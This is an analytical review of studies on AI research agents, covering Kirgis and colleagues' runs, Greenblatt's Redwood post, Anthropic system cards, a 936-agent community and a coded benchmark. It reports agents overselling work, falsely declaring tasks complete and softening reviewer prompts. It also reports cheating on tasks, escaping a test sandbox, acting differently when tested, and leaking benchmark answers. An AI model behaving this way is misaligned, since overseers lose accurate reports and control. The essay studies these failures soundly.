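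The agents received this criticism while they still had time and money to act on it, but they mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats until they could describe the paper as honest. Africa remarked during the run that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

The agents had some excuse for continuing to revise, because the referee buried fatal objections among minor ones and mostly returned a "Weak Reject" for work that the experts rejected outright. An author who receives a "Weak Reject" can reasonably think that one more robustness check will be enough. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the agents might have changed course if the reviews had been better calibrated, a question that experiments on model confidence can address more directly. But the tabular agent received ten weak rejections in a row, and by the fifth or sixth it had good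 reason to conclude that revising the draft was not working, however close to acceptance each review rated the draft.

It is less clear that the referee could recognise good work. Both papers deserved rejection, so a referee that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. This matters for Kirgis and colleagues' suggestion that such reviews could serve as a training signal. The referee's specific objections are better evidence than its verdicts that it can detect flaws.

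The agents also handled disagreement between reviewers badly. One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, while reviews from the other tools and the agents' own referee were far less favourable. One of them pointed out that the results depended on single cases. Both agents gave the lenient review too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

### The rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol

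To find out whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. They also had another instance of the model review the paper whenever the agent stopped with time and money left. The scaffold then sent the agent the review and restarted it.

This agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses before it began to scale up a candidate, and the few hundred dollars left for writing paid for only a couple of drafts. It found and used a dataset with real shifts, a clear improvement on the Opus runs. It also registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. But its experiments were again too small, and Kirgis and colleagues saw no novel contribution in the paper. This is their own judgment, as they report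 no grade for it from the original authors.

The rerun makes it unlikely that one faulty scaffold or one company's model explains the failures. It provides less evidence about self-monitoring than it could have, because the money ran out before the loop that returns rejected papers to the agent could do much. That loop is a form of outside control, so it should reduce failures caused by poor self-monitoring. An agent with a larger budget, or one that had held half its budget in reserve, would have tested this better.

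Two pilot runs with Opus 4.8, with reasoning switched off, had already produced the same failures, as well as worse writing and a shallower reading of the literature. After the pilots, the team asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to study the logs and improve the scaffold. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, the same kind of mistake the tabular agent had made. Fable 5 was judging other agents' work and had no draft of its own to defend, so missing judgment explains its mistake more easily than poor self-monitoring does.

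### What the runs say about the three explanations

If training had given the agents an incentive to claim success, we would expect the two papers to look different. Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and all the code that the agents committed, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The personas agent ran the comparison that refuted its own headline claim. The tabular agent found a reversal that might have made a dull paper interesting, but kept checking until it found that the result didn't hold. It would be useful to know whether it checked results that supported its negative finding as thoroughly. In five cases subagents invented or misrepresented results, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every one.

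Kirgis and colleagues, however, define reward hacking narrowly, as winning a high score for a marketable claim that the evidence does not support. An exaggerated negative result doesn't fit that definition, but "no signal exists" is still an overclaim. The agent had to deliver a paper and could not abstain, which may have encouraged the overclaim, since a proof that no signal can work would contribute more than a report that six signals failed. An agent could overclaim for this reason even if its training had not encouraged it to.

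An incentive to appear careful is harder to rule out than an incentive to appear successful. The human graders' form included an instruction to reward authors for candour about limitations. Nguyen gave the tabular paper the lowest mark for quality but still called its honesty "commendable". If earlier graders reacted the same way during the model's training, adding a caveat would have been an easy way to gain marks, though the logs cannot confirm this.

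Poor self-monitoring fits part of the record. The system detected the worst flaws in its work but did not rethink the project in response. The agents could still change course within the project, where they corrected almost anything. They debugged crashing machines, reran analyses and withdrew claims.

Missing judgment explains the widest range of these errors: using convenient data, drawing conclusions that the tests were too small to support, and treating criticisms as equally important. It does not easily explain why the referee, which ran in a fresh session, correctly stated the tabular paper's central error. The system evidently had some of the necessary judgment. It could say that six statistics prove little, but it did not treat this as a reason to start again.

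The study's limits affect these interpretations more than they affect the grades. There were five runs, including the two pilots. Readers can check only one of the two main runs in full, because the other original paper is still unpublished and the team has withheld that agent's logs and paper. Africa and Nguyen co-authored the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had answered the same questions in their own way. In a side comment that he would have left out of a real review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". An anonymous referee would not have had this complaint. Still, both men were confident in their scores, and even the lenient AI referee rejected the drafts.

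The diagnosis depends more heavily on the people who made it. The core team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and it discloses this. Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators answered a survey about what they expected. Seven said that if the agents failed, the likely cause would be poor creativity and judgment, and two said poor metacognition. The final diagnosis resembles that majority view. However, the researchers did not simply find what they had predicted. Nearly everyone expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve, but the agents overcame every technical obstacle except one. The team also found no hidden experiments in the logs, although seven collaborators had expected selective reporting or a hunt for significant results.

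No person attempted the same task, either. Kirgis and colleagues think a human researcher might have backtracked earlier and more effectively, which seems likely. The original authors had months and far more computing power, so a few doctoral students given the same six days would have made a useful comparison.

### Overexcitement in an earlier system

Not all research agents are as restrained as the Opus 4.8 agents. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take a machine-learning idea through to a finished paper, three of which failed. Six agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the planning and evaluation, and Claude Code, with the older models Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, wrote the code and the papers. One recurring fault was "overexcitement", in which the models declared success despite obvious failures and described ordinary work as the first of its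 kind.

One failed attempt closely resembles the load-forecasting run. The agents wanted to improve Dreamer, a system that learns to act by predicting what its environment will do next. They rebuilt Dreamer as a baseline but fed it zeros instead of real rewards, so part of it learned nothing. The baseline performed 95% below published figures, but the agents still tested their hypothesis against it. The forum summary of *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* lists such dummy rewards among the faulty outputs that the models presented as successful validation. A separate evaluation agent eventually called the setup broken.

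Trehan and Chopra think the overexcitement probably comes from training on human ratings, which rewards a model for being agreeable. They did not test this, and their account includes another cause. The evaluating agents often relied on the coding agent's reports and did not look at the raw logs. An evaluator that reads only a positive summary can miss a failure even if it has good judgment and no incentive to please. Training might explain why the summaries were positive, but they went uncorrected because the evaluators did not check them against the logs.

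In another attempt, agents gave up the central idea because it was hard to build. A tree-search planner completed less than 1% of its training steps in an hour, so Claude Code replaced it with a simpler, standard method that kept some of the original purpose. The evaluator noticed that the method's name no longer described the program. The experiment was useless anyway, because the task was so easy that both the new method and the baseline got a perfect safety score.

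The successful attempt also began with a failure. The agents proposed to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, by giving a model the same prompt several times and measuring how much the meaning of its answers varied. The method missed 85% to 98% of harmful prompts. An agent that decided on revisions then changed the question from whether the method works to why it fails. The main reason was that well-trained models refuse in nearly identical words, so the method classified those prompts as safe. The paper was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a venue that required AI systems as first authors, and its human reviewer scored it a borderline accept.

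The tabular agent had also turned a failed detector into a negative paper, but the jailbreak paper identified a mechanism and limited its conclusion to the variant tested. A scaffold with an explicit step for reconsidering the idea may have helped. People also helped by choosing a project that avoided complicated training, catching faulty outputs that the evaluators had missed, and toning down the draft's claims. Trehan and Chopra did not systematically compare designs, so they cannot say which of these made the difference. Their models were also older than Opus 4.8 and had a different scaffold, so the difference in honesty between the two studies has no single obvious cause.

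### Honest null results in 180 runs

*NeuriCo* describes a system of the same name, whose developers ran agents 180 times on more than 60 machine-learning ideas during a 20-week community competition. The agents were good at summarising literature and selecting data, and they honestly reported null results in their statistical analyses. Overall, the developers concluded that the agents execute well but "cannot judge research quality".

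This matches the Opus 4.8 runs and is further evidence that agents can report a failure honestly and still do poor research. The abstract contains no rates for these failures and no account of how the developers judged quality, so the larger number of runs adds breadth more than precision.

Agents in ChicagoHAI's *NeuriCo* always proceed to an experiment, and they create synthetic data when they find no suitable dataset. This keeps a run from stalling, but it also prevents the agent from stopping when the available data cannot answer the question, as a researcher with good judgment might. An agent that builds a weak experiment on invented data may therefore be following its design rather than showing poor judgment. Developers could learn more about the agents' judgment by letting them decline some ideas and asking experts whether they declined the right ones.

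### Creativity, judgment or lock-in

Kirgis and colleagues disagreed about why their agents never started over. Some blamed a lack of creativity. Others saw failures of reasoning and logic, or what they called epistemic lock-in, in which an agent holds on to its early conclusions and cannot use feedback productively. The paper also mentions myopia and functional fixedness, the psychologists' term for seeing only an object's usual use. The researchers chose the label "creative problem solving" because it describes what the task required, and they left open which mechanism failed.

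The labels have different consequences. An uncreative agent has run out of ideas, and more reviews will not give it new ones. A locked-in agent might have good ideas but interpret everything through its existing draft. An agent with poor judgment may think of a good alternative and then reject it after a bad test. Both experts found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, which is evidence against a general lack of ideas. However, inventing a new approach after six have failed is harder, and nobody graded that separately.

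*The Life of a Negative Result* (2026), an unsigned blog post, argues that the agents gave up their claims but kept their draft. It contrasts them with agents in a benchmark by the company Prime Intellect, where a live score showed how fast each version of a small language model trained. There, Claude Opus 5 retested a setting it had earlier dismissed, after other parts of the system had changed, and got its best result so far. If the post describes the run correctly, agents can reopen a closed question when they have a score to guide them. Lock-in would then be due more to the lack of a score than to a fixed trait. The comparison is loose because both the model and the kind of task were different. A reader's comment under *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* raises a similar difficulty within that study, suggesting that deciding when to stop exploring, or when work is good enough,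 may depend on the scaffold as much as on the model.

Expert readers can establish that the tabular agent's conclusion did not follow, and they can see in the log that the agent gave up its search before it asked for any review. They cannot see what the agent would have done in other circumstances, which is what the dispute is about. An experimenter could test this by giving a fresh instance of the same model the project's data and failed tests as of hour fourteen, without the draft or the earlier reasoning. If the fresh instance found a promising new direction, lock-in would be the better explanation for the original failure. If it had nothing to propose, the better explanation would be a lack of creativity. If it proposed something good and then discarded it after another tiny test, the better explanation would be poor judgment. The agents could have started subagents with a clean context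 at any time and routinely did so for other work, but they rarely used them to restart the research.

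## Agents observed in everyday use and in a large agent community

Kirgis and colleagues read their logs closely, but they had only five runs. People who work with agents every day see many more projects, though few keep systematic records. Ryan Greenblatt gives one detailed account in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which he wrote in April 2026 for the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He draws mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

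Greenblatt reports that the models oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. They do this mostly on large or difficult tasks whose results a program can't easily check. He calls the tendency "apparent-success-seeking". He suspects it comes from a mix of habits that were rewarded in training, helped along by motivated reasoning, and doesn't think the models are plotting.

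In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits. The model added asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they covered had not changed. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it replied that it had not. He then told it to remove the old versions, and it again left part of the work undone without saying so.

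In a simpler case, a model building a dataset of multi-step questions put the answer to an intermediate step into the question. When asked to show some of the data, it presented a tidy sample without comment, but it named the flaw at once when Greenblatt asked if there were any issues. In another, a model ran a script to set up new machines, saw the script print errors, and reported that the job was done.

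Greenblatt tried to stop this with his scaffold software, which did not let the model finish until it had output a sentence declaring that it had completed the task and gone through a checklist. Sometimes the model output the sentence when it was false. It also cited time limits that did not exist, or described missing work as future work. Having a second model review the result helped, but misleading write-ups sometimes fooled the reviewer too.

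### Why Greenblatt blames training

Greenblatt thinks the main cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade. The parts that models skipped were typically ones they were likely to get wrong and that a program couldn't easily check. Suppose an agent would fail such a part 60% of the time, and a grader detects every failed part but only 20% of missing ones. If the grader deducts one point for each failed or missing part it detects, attempting the part loses 0.6 points on average and skipping it loses 0.2. Training would then favour skipping the part and not disclosing the omission.

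The timing of the early stops also suggests to him that training is a cause. Opus 4.5 often declared a task complete just before it filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. If runs that overflowed the window scored badly in training, finishing early would have improved the score. Opus 4.6 has a window five times as large, at a million tokens (word fragments), and it tended to stop well before the end, at perhaps 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. An overflow penalty explains this later pattern less well.

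He also found that the models tended to avoid testing a whole program from end to end, favoring narrow tests of single functions that they were likely to pass. He guesses that failed tests were associated with low reward in training, but adds that the models may simply have poor judgment about testing. When agents launched their own reviewers, they sometimes wrote instructions that produced a softer review. Carelessness alone seems unlikely to explain why they did this repeatedly.

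One of Greenblatt's cases fits the incentive explanation less well. Several agents had worked in parallel on raising a score, and one had blatantly cheated. Greenblatt asked another model to merge their approaches and describe the differences. That model did not clearly flag the cheating, although it confirmed the cheating immediately when he asked. It had no work of its own to protect. Perhaps training had taught it to avoid reporting bad news in general, or perhaps it misjudged what he would want to know.

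Replies to the post disputed the cause more than the behaviour. A reader of the Redwood Research blog asked how to distinguish a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it. Greenblatt conceded that for many of his examples he can't fully separate the two. The models readily admitted problems when asked, which suggests that they already had the information, but the question may have prompted them to check for the first time. Settling this would require searching the trajectory for signs that the model had noticed the problem before it reported success.

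An employee of an AI company replied that current models do not strategically cover up mistakes and generally admit them when asked. Greenblatt agreed that models generally admit mistakes when asked, and said he probably agreed with most of the rest. This doesn't rule out the incentive explanation, which doesn't require models to plan to deceive.

Greenblatt had also written that he would call a human colleague who behaved this way pathologically dishonest. Another commenter objected that a manager who saw a hundred junior employees make the same beginner's mistake wouldn't conclude that they were all dishonest. That is a fair objection to the label, but it doesn't explain why every new session makes the same mistake.

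Other replies added cases, including one that quoted a Harvard physicist who had asked Claude for a plot with an uncertainty band. Claude decided that one source of uncertainty was too large and dropped it, then smoothed the curve to make it look better. Missing judgment should produce errors in both directions, including uncertainty bands that are too wide, but these changes all made the result look better. However, a physicist is more likely to write about a faked plot than about an overcautious one.

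One commenter suggested instead that the misbehaviour begins when a model has met setbacks and treats the task as hopeless. This person found that describing failed tests as useful diagnostics worked surprisingly well, whereas Greenblatt found that models often ignored forceful instructions to be thorough. Encouragement may work when orders fail, but neither of them counted how often their approach worked.

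### Hard to do or hard to check

Greenblatt's inference depends on where the failures occur. If they cluster in tasks that graders can't check, faulty grading is a plausible cause. But tasks that are hard to check are often also hard to do. For example, it is difficult both to design an informative experiment and to recognise whether someone else has designed one. An agent that lacked research judgment would therefore fail at the same tasks even if its rewards were sound.

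A task that is easy to do but hard to check would distinguish missing judgment from trained incentives. An experimenter could give an agent 300 interview transcripts and ask it to note every complaint about price. Any current model can do this for one transcript, so missing judgment should cause few failures. A grader would have to reread every transcript to check the answer, so an agent trained by hurried graders might read some of the files and report on all of them. The experimenter could plant complaints in known places and check the log to see which files the agent opened.

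Two variations would test for other causes. An agent that had lost track of a long job should do much better with ten transcripts than with 300. An agent that skips work because it expects not to be caught should read all 300 if it is warned that a program will check every one. The warning might also remind a forgetful agent to be thorough, so the experimenter would need a third group that gets that reminder with no mention of the program.

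Nobody in the exchange had run such a test, but some of the anecdotes come close. Reporting that a script printed errors takes no research judgment. One commenter wrote that several times a week Opus 4.6 breaks something and then calls the newly failing test a "pre-existing failure", almost never having checked whether the test failed before. It could easily find out by running the test on the old code. Because these tasks are easy both to do and to check, the failures count against missing judgment as the explanation. They also count against the simplest version of Greenblatt's explanation, unless the graders in training didn't run the check either.

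Some people told Greenblatt that OpenAI's Codex oversells its work less, though it is also less competent at loosely specified tasks. If so, a less competent agent can be more honest, as the incentive explanation predicts. This evidence is secondhand, and Greenblatt's own use is unusual. He often runs agents unsupervised for long periods on tasks near the limit of their ability, and he says that people who work closely with a model on ordinary software will see fewer of these failures.

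### What developers measure

AI companies have far more records than any one user, and they publish some of their findings in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises a review of 886 sessions of real work inside Anthropic, published in the company's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The review identified six recurring kinds of failure. Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort, presented guesses as facts, and bypassed safety restrictions without finding out why they existed. Greenblatt and the commenters describe the same behaviour in older models, and Anthropic reported it despite having a commercial reason to play it down.

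Digital Applied (2026), a technology vendor, reports from the same card that the new model gave dishonest summaries of code 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Such a large drop makes a fixed inability to report honestly unlikely, but it doesn't show what caused the improvement, since Sonnet is a smaller line of models and the two differ in both capability and training. A model that rarely gives dishonest code summaries in a test can also still present guesses as facts in daily work, where tasks are longer and nobody has prepared the flaw in advance.

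*Claude Mythos Preview*'s April 2026 card, as *Section 4a* summarises it, rated the model's behaviour as a coding agent from 0 to 10 on six qualities. Honesty scored 10 when the model had a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a task. A score at the top of the scale can't show further improvement or failures that appear only on harder work. The card also included a separate, broader audit of 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios, some of which gave the model real software tools.

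Greenblatt doubted at the time that Mythos Preview had solved the problems he describes. He noted that it still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks despite clear instructions not to. He also argued that tests on a fixed set of tasks become less informative as models improve, because overselling appears mostly near the limit of what a model can do. People give a better model harder work, so its failure rate in real use may stay the same while its test score improves.

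He nevertheless gave developers about a 70% chance of greatly reducing these behaviours within a year, and about a 45% chance of virtually eliminating them, on tasks as hard for the new models as his were for the old ones. But he expects similar behaviour to persist where even human experts disagree about what good work is, which is one reason he worries about handing alignment research to such models.

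Some measured misbehaviour has fallen quickly since then. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weak sandbox, an isolated environment they were supposed to stay inside. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2 in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). These figures measure only how often the models used forbidden means, and an agent that obeys every boundary can still exaggerate its results.

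The new models were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model reports more carefully when it suspects a test, tests will overstate its honesty, and the gap between the card and users' experience will grow.

Judgment has improved less visibly. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes a description of an exercise in which Anthropic had participants use Mythos 5.2 on demanding scientific scenarios, including one about bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Most participants said they couldn't have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. But Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing literature of only shallow relevance and overestimating the novelty of small variations on existing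 work. It said earlier models had the same fault. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 had also reported no improvement on several weaknesses that kept an earlier model from substituting for scarce experts in biology.

Overestimating novelty is a form of overclaiming, and missing judgment explains this case well. A model that doesn't know which differences matter can't properly compare its idea with the literature. An incentive to impress would also encourage the model to overstate novelty, but it wouldn't explain why the model also misjudged which technical details were important.

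### A community of 936 agents

Most of these observations concern one agent and one user. The largest study of agents working among other agents is the preprint *A Society of AI Scientists*. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, dates it to 19 November 2026. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a platform for discussing preprints, led the work with about forty co-authors. For twelve weeks, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents that shared a preprint server and a chat workspace. The agents produced 936 studies, most of which trained or examined language models of at most 14 billion parameters.

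In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) reports that people chose the topics, set the budgets and provided the machines, but were meant to leave all programming and editing to the agents. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents exchanged around 9,500 messages, and a ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from. According to Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, the laboratories reported their own interventions and nobody fully verified them, so it is uncertain how far people kept to their role.

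Before publishing, 20 of the first laboratory's 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims a total of 32 times, often within hours. Times Higher Education reports that one agent began its message "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE". Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited both equally often. Only 22.6% of all studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

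These agents could evidently detect errors and act on them at least some of the time. The rates don't measure how many errors went uncorrected, and correcting an error in a chat room is easier than abandoning a project. Still, the rates are hard to reconcile with a general drive to claim success. If training had produced such a drive, a community that gave credit for failures was enough to weaken it.

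In the final week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, in which agents were authors, referees and editors. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65. When a credit outage stopped the referees, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead and found a serious flaw in each within 15 minutes. One program checked answers by looking them up in the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third overwrote failed attempts with correct answers.

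Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission. It found that benchmark answers had leaked into its experiment and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. The agent could have found the flaw earlier but looked only after it had seen others caught. Poor self-monitoring explains this well, but so would a trained incentive if the warning made the agent expect someone to read its code.

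Referees who saw only the text were much less useful. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. The editor wrote that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". A guest editor wrote programs to test 276 of the referees' criticisms against the papers' data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 (about half) overturned the paper's main conclusion. So did 24 (a fifth) of the 120 minor ones, which an author who trusted the labels would have missed.

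### Careful numbers, overstated nulls

The study's most favourable result for the agents came when two of Google's Gemini models rated 202 agent papers and 202 matched human preprints without seeing who had written them. On claim calibration, or how closely a paper's claims match its evidence, the agents averaged 9.32 out of 10 and the human authors 7.23, according to the Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). The agents led by a similar margin on experimental rigour.

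These scores seem inconsistent with another finding, that 68% of 552 abstracts with null results treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none. The withdrawn paper shows why this is a mistake. Its two accuracies match 44 and 31 correct answers out of 48. If the sample size was 48, the true accuracy after the correction could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 77%. Where guessing would give 50% accuracy, such a result neither establishes an effect nor rules out a large one.

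The most likely reason the findings seem to conflict is that the judges read only text. "We found no effect" sounds modest even when the experiment was too small to find one, and a paper full of caveats seems careful even if they miss its real flaws. The researchers also tested 21 configurations of text-only judges, and every one failed a simple check involving text with scrambled words. The 9.32 is therefore weak evidence that the agents' conclusions were sound, though it is better evidence that they wrote like careful authors.

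Maier notes that the agents' overall lead in calibration was due entirely to the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints. This suggests that procedure strongly affects how agents report their work. But the laboratories chose their own models, topics and budgets, and nobody assigned agents to them at random, so the procedure may not account for the whole difference.

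A simple incentive to report success does not easily explain overstated null results, since these agents were reporting failures. But once negative results count as much as positive ones, a sweeping negative claim may look like a better contribution than an inconclusive test. Missing judgment is the simpler explanation. The agents misjudged how much a null result shows, as when the tabular agent concluded from six failed signals that none exists. Rerunning the code may not expose this error, because every number can be right. Human authors make the same error, so the agents may also have learned it from published papers, though the study gives no human rate for comparison.

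### Few new ideas

The agents did worse on originality. The researchers compared 125 agent studies on continual learning (teaching a model new material without making it forget the old) with 166 human papers that major conferences had accepted. Humans introduced a new method, concept, benchmark or problem setting in 89% of their papers, and agents did so in 20% of their studies. Humans proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method in 76% of their papers, compared with 11% for the agents. In most of their studies, the agents diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and proposed no solution.

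The true gap is probably smaller. Conferences select papers partly for novelty and rarely accept a fix that performs worse than existing methods, while the agents' server published negative results on the same terms as positive ones. A fairer comparison would include rejected human papers or use only the best agent studies. When Gemini models compared the agents' papers with ordinary preprints, they rated the human papers only 0.39 points out of 10 higher for novelty. That may understate the human lead, since a model that overestimates the novelty of small variations is a poor judge of originality.

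Working alongside other agents did not seem to help. Chains of citations between agents went no deeper than chance would predict, so few studies built on a series of earlier ones. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader's approach instead of exploring. In the Prime Intellect case, however, a live score apparently helped a single agent return to an idea it had dismissed. The two results are compatible because an agent can use its own score to check whether its latest change worked, while seeing other agents' scores mostly draws its attention to whichever idea happened to succeed first.

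The same surroundings therefore affected honest reporting and originality differently. Credit for negative results and access to the code exposed bad claims and were associated with more corrections, but neither led the agents to ask better questions. This favours missing judgment as the explanation for their narrow choice of projects, though training could also have contributed by rewarding small studies that an agent is sure to finish. The community never offered extra credit for new methods, so it is unclear how much more original the agents could have been with that incentive.

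According to Times Higher Education, agents without human direction clustered around small open-weight models and incremental variants of benchmarks. Their circumstances also narrowed the choice, since small models are what a limited budget can pay for and people had chosen the broad themes. After the twelve weeks, people had to go through the studies to decide which results deserved attention.

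## Failures coded across thousands of runs

Case studies and users' reports can show that a failure happens, but not how often. To measure frequency, researchers check every run in a large set against the same list of failures, a method called coding. Fei and colleagues coded 800 runs.

They built their task set, AutoResearchEval, from published papers. They started with 5,878 candidates, dropped papers that needed a physical laboratory or private data and questions that a single lookup could answer, and ended up with 100 tasks in seven fields. Each task describes what researchers in the field believed and what remained unexplained, but leaves out the paper's findings. Seventy tasks are open-ended and 30 set a numerical target. Eight model-scaffold pairings each attempted every task once.

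### How the coding works

Experts read complete trajectories and wrote down every failure they saw, without a prepared list. They grouped, split and merged these notes until further reading turned up nothing new, and ended with 45 patterns. Three experts then labelled the same 50 runs independently over five rounds, refining the definitions as they went.

Raw agreement makes coders look better than they are, because most patterns are absent from most runs. Two people who each ticked a fifth of the patterns at random would still agree 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

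κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when coders agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. The experts reached 0.85 in their last round.

Coding all 800 runs by hand would have cost too much, so Fei and colleagues used Claude Opus 5, working as an agent, as a judge. For each run, the judge gets the log, code, data and report, and it can rerun calculations. It describes the flaws in its own words and cites evidence such as a log line or a figure. A second pass then matches each flaw to one of the 45 patterns or to none. On the experts' 50 runs, the judge agreed with them on 92.1% of decisions (kappa 0.75). Many failures are visible only in the files, and when the same model read only the transcript, in a single pass, kappa fell to 0.53 and the share of expert-marked failures it found fell from 80.7% to 63.5%.

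The rates may still be too high, because the judge had a quota, and a reviewer with a quota will find faults even in good work. The instructions asked for 25 to 40 issues per run, and a checking program normally rejected any analysis with fewer than 28. After a rejection, the judge had to add at least five more. Other rules did discourage padding, and every analysis had to credit the agent's real strengths.

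If the agreement figures pool all patterns and runs, they imply that the experts marked about 11 patterns per run in the sample. The judge marked an average of 16 across all 800 runs. Either the sample contained better research, or the judge applied its labels more freely to the full set. The judge coded only agents' work, so there is no rate for human researchers to compare with.

### What the judge found

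Fei and colleagues sort the 45 patterns into four categories. Grounding covers claims that don't match the code, data or sources. Depth covers shallow reasoning, passive self-review and failure to change plans. Integrity covers shortcuts, gamed metrics and overclaiming. Engineering covers crashes and broken files, and accounts for only 7.9% of the 12,712 failures the judge recorded. This agrees with the case studies, where agents overcame nearly every technical obstacle.

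| What the agent does | Share of 800 runs | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a severe flaw in self-review and leaves it uncorrected | 82.5% | Depth |
| Overclaims or conceals negative results | 78.1% | Integrity |
| Draws a conclusion that the method does not support | 77.5% | Grounding |
| Runs code that differs from the method it describes | 72.1% | Grounding |
| Validates a result in a circular way or relies on a shortcut | 69.0% | Integrity |
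| Misses a fatal flaw in self-review | 62.8% | Depth |
| Notes counterevidence and ignores it in the conclusion | 60.8% | Integrity |
| Persists with a dead-end approach | 20.2% | Depth |
| Gives up at the first difficulty | 16.1% | Depth |
| Invents a flaw in self-review | 0.4% | Grounding |

Over-persistence is far less common here than overclaiming. The judge found it in 162 runs, and with reservations in another 89. Fei and colleagues group it with two other failures to change plan, and the three together make up 11% of the depth category. One of the other two is giving up early, so the 11% does not measure over-persistence alone.

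The 20.2% may also be an underestimate. These runs lasted at most four hours, which left agents little time to persist with a failing approach. The judge also needs some sign in the log that an approach was failing, and there is no such sign if the agent never ran a proper test. A related pattern, getting stuck in a narrow set of hypotheses, was definite in 23% of runs and possible in another 39%.

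It can be hard to tell whether an agent gave up too early. One agent had to recover hidden physical parameters in six sub-problems, and its score was its average improvement over published methods. It scored −12.1 on one sub-problem, which pulled the average down to −2.03. The agent correctly identified this as the main problem, made one more attempt, and decided that the data were too limited. It then worked on a sub-problem where it already beat the published method, raising that score from 0.38 to 0.79 and the average by 0.07. Improving the worst score from −12.1 to −11.7 would have raised the average by the same amount.

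Fei and colleagues describe this as a correct diagnosis followed by the wrong response. But if the data really were too limited, moving on was sensible. The doubtful step was concluding that the data were too limited after one more failed attempt, which misjudges how much a single test can show.

One of the rates seems to conflict with the case studies. The judge recorded overclaiming or selective reporting in 86 of 100 runs with Opus 4.8, but Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in their runs with the same model. Definitions explain part of the difference, since the judge's category includes any exaggeration and would probably cover the tabular agent's claim that no signal exists. The conditions also differed, because Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents six days and a referee whose objections the agents could answer. If those conditions made the same model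 more honest, training has not given it a fixed tendency to conceal failure.

### Testing the single diagnosis

Fei and colleagues base their diagnosis of a missing "metacognitive loop" on these counts. They attribute grounding failures to not checking results against evidence, depth failures to not acting on known flaws, and integrity failures to not asking whether the method was legitimate. These three categories contain 92.1% of recorded failures. The same failures appear in all eight pairings, including those with the strongest models, so they conclude that the deficit lies in the models rather than in any particular scaffold.

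The counts can't establish a common cause, because the team assigned each pattern to a category by definition. Leaving a flaw uncorrected after self-review counts as a depth failure, while ignoring known counterevidence in the conclusion counts as an integrity failure, although the two behaviours are nearly the same. Fei and colleagues use a broken baseline to illustrate the depth failure, but they classify the load-forecasting run, which also had a broken baseline, as an integrity failure.

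The ranking of the categories depends on how types of failure are assigned to them. Integrity is the largest at 33.5% of failures, followed by grounding at 31.0% and depth at 27.6%. If ignored counterevidence moved from integrity to depth, depth would become the largest at 31.4% and integrity the smallest of the three at 29.7%. The team did not run an experiment to test whether the three categories share a cause. Such an experiment could add a forced comparison between the report and the files, then check whether failures declined in all three.

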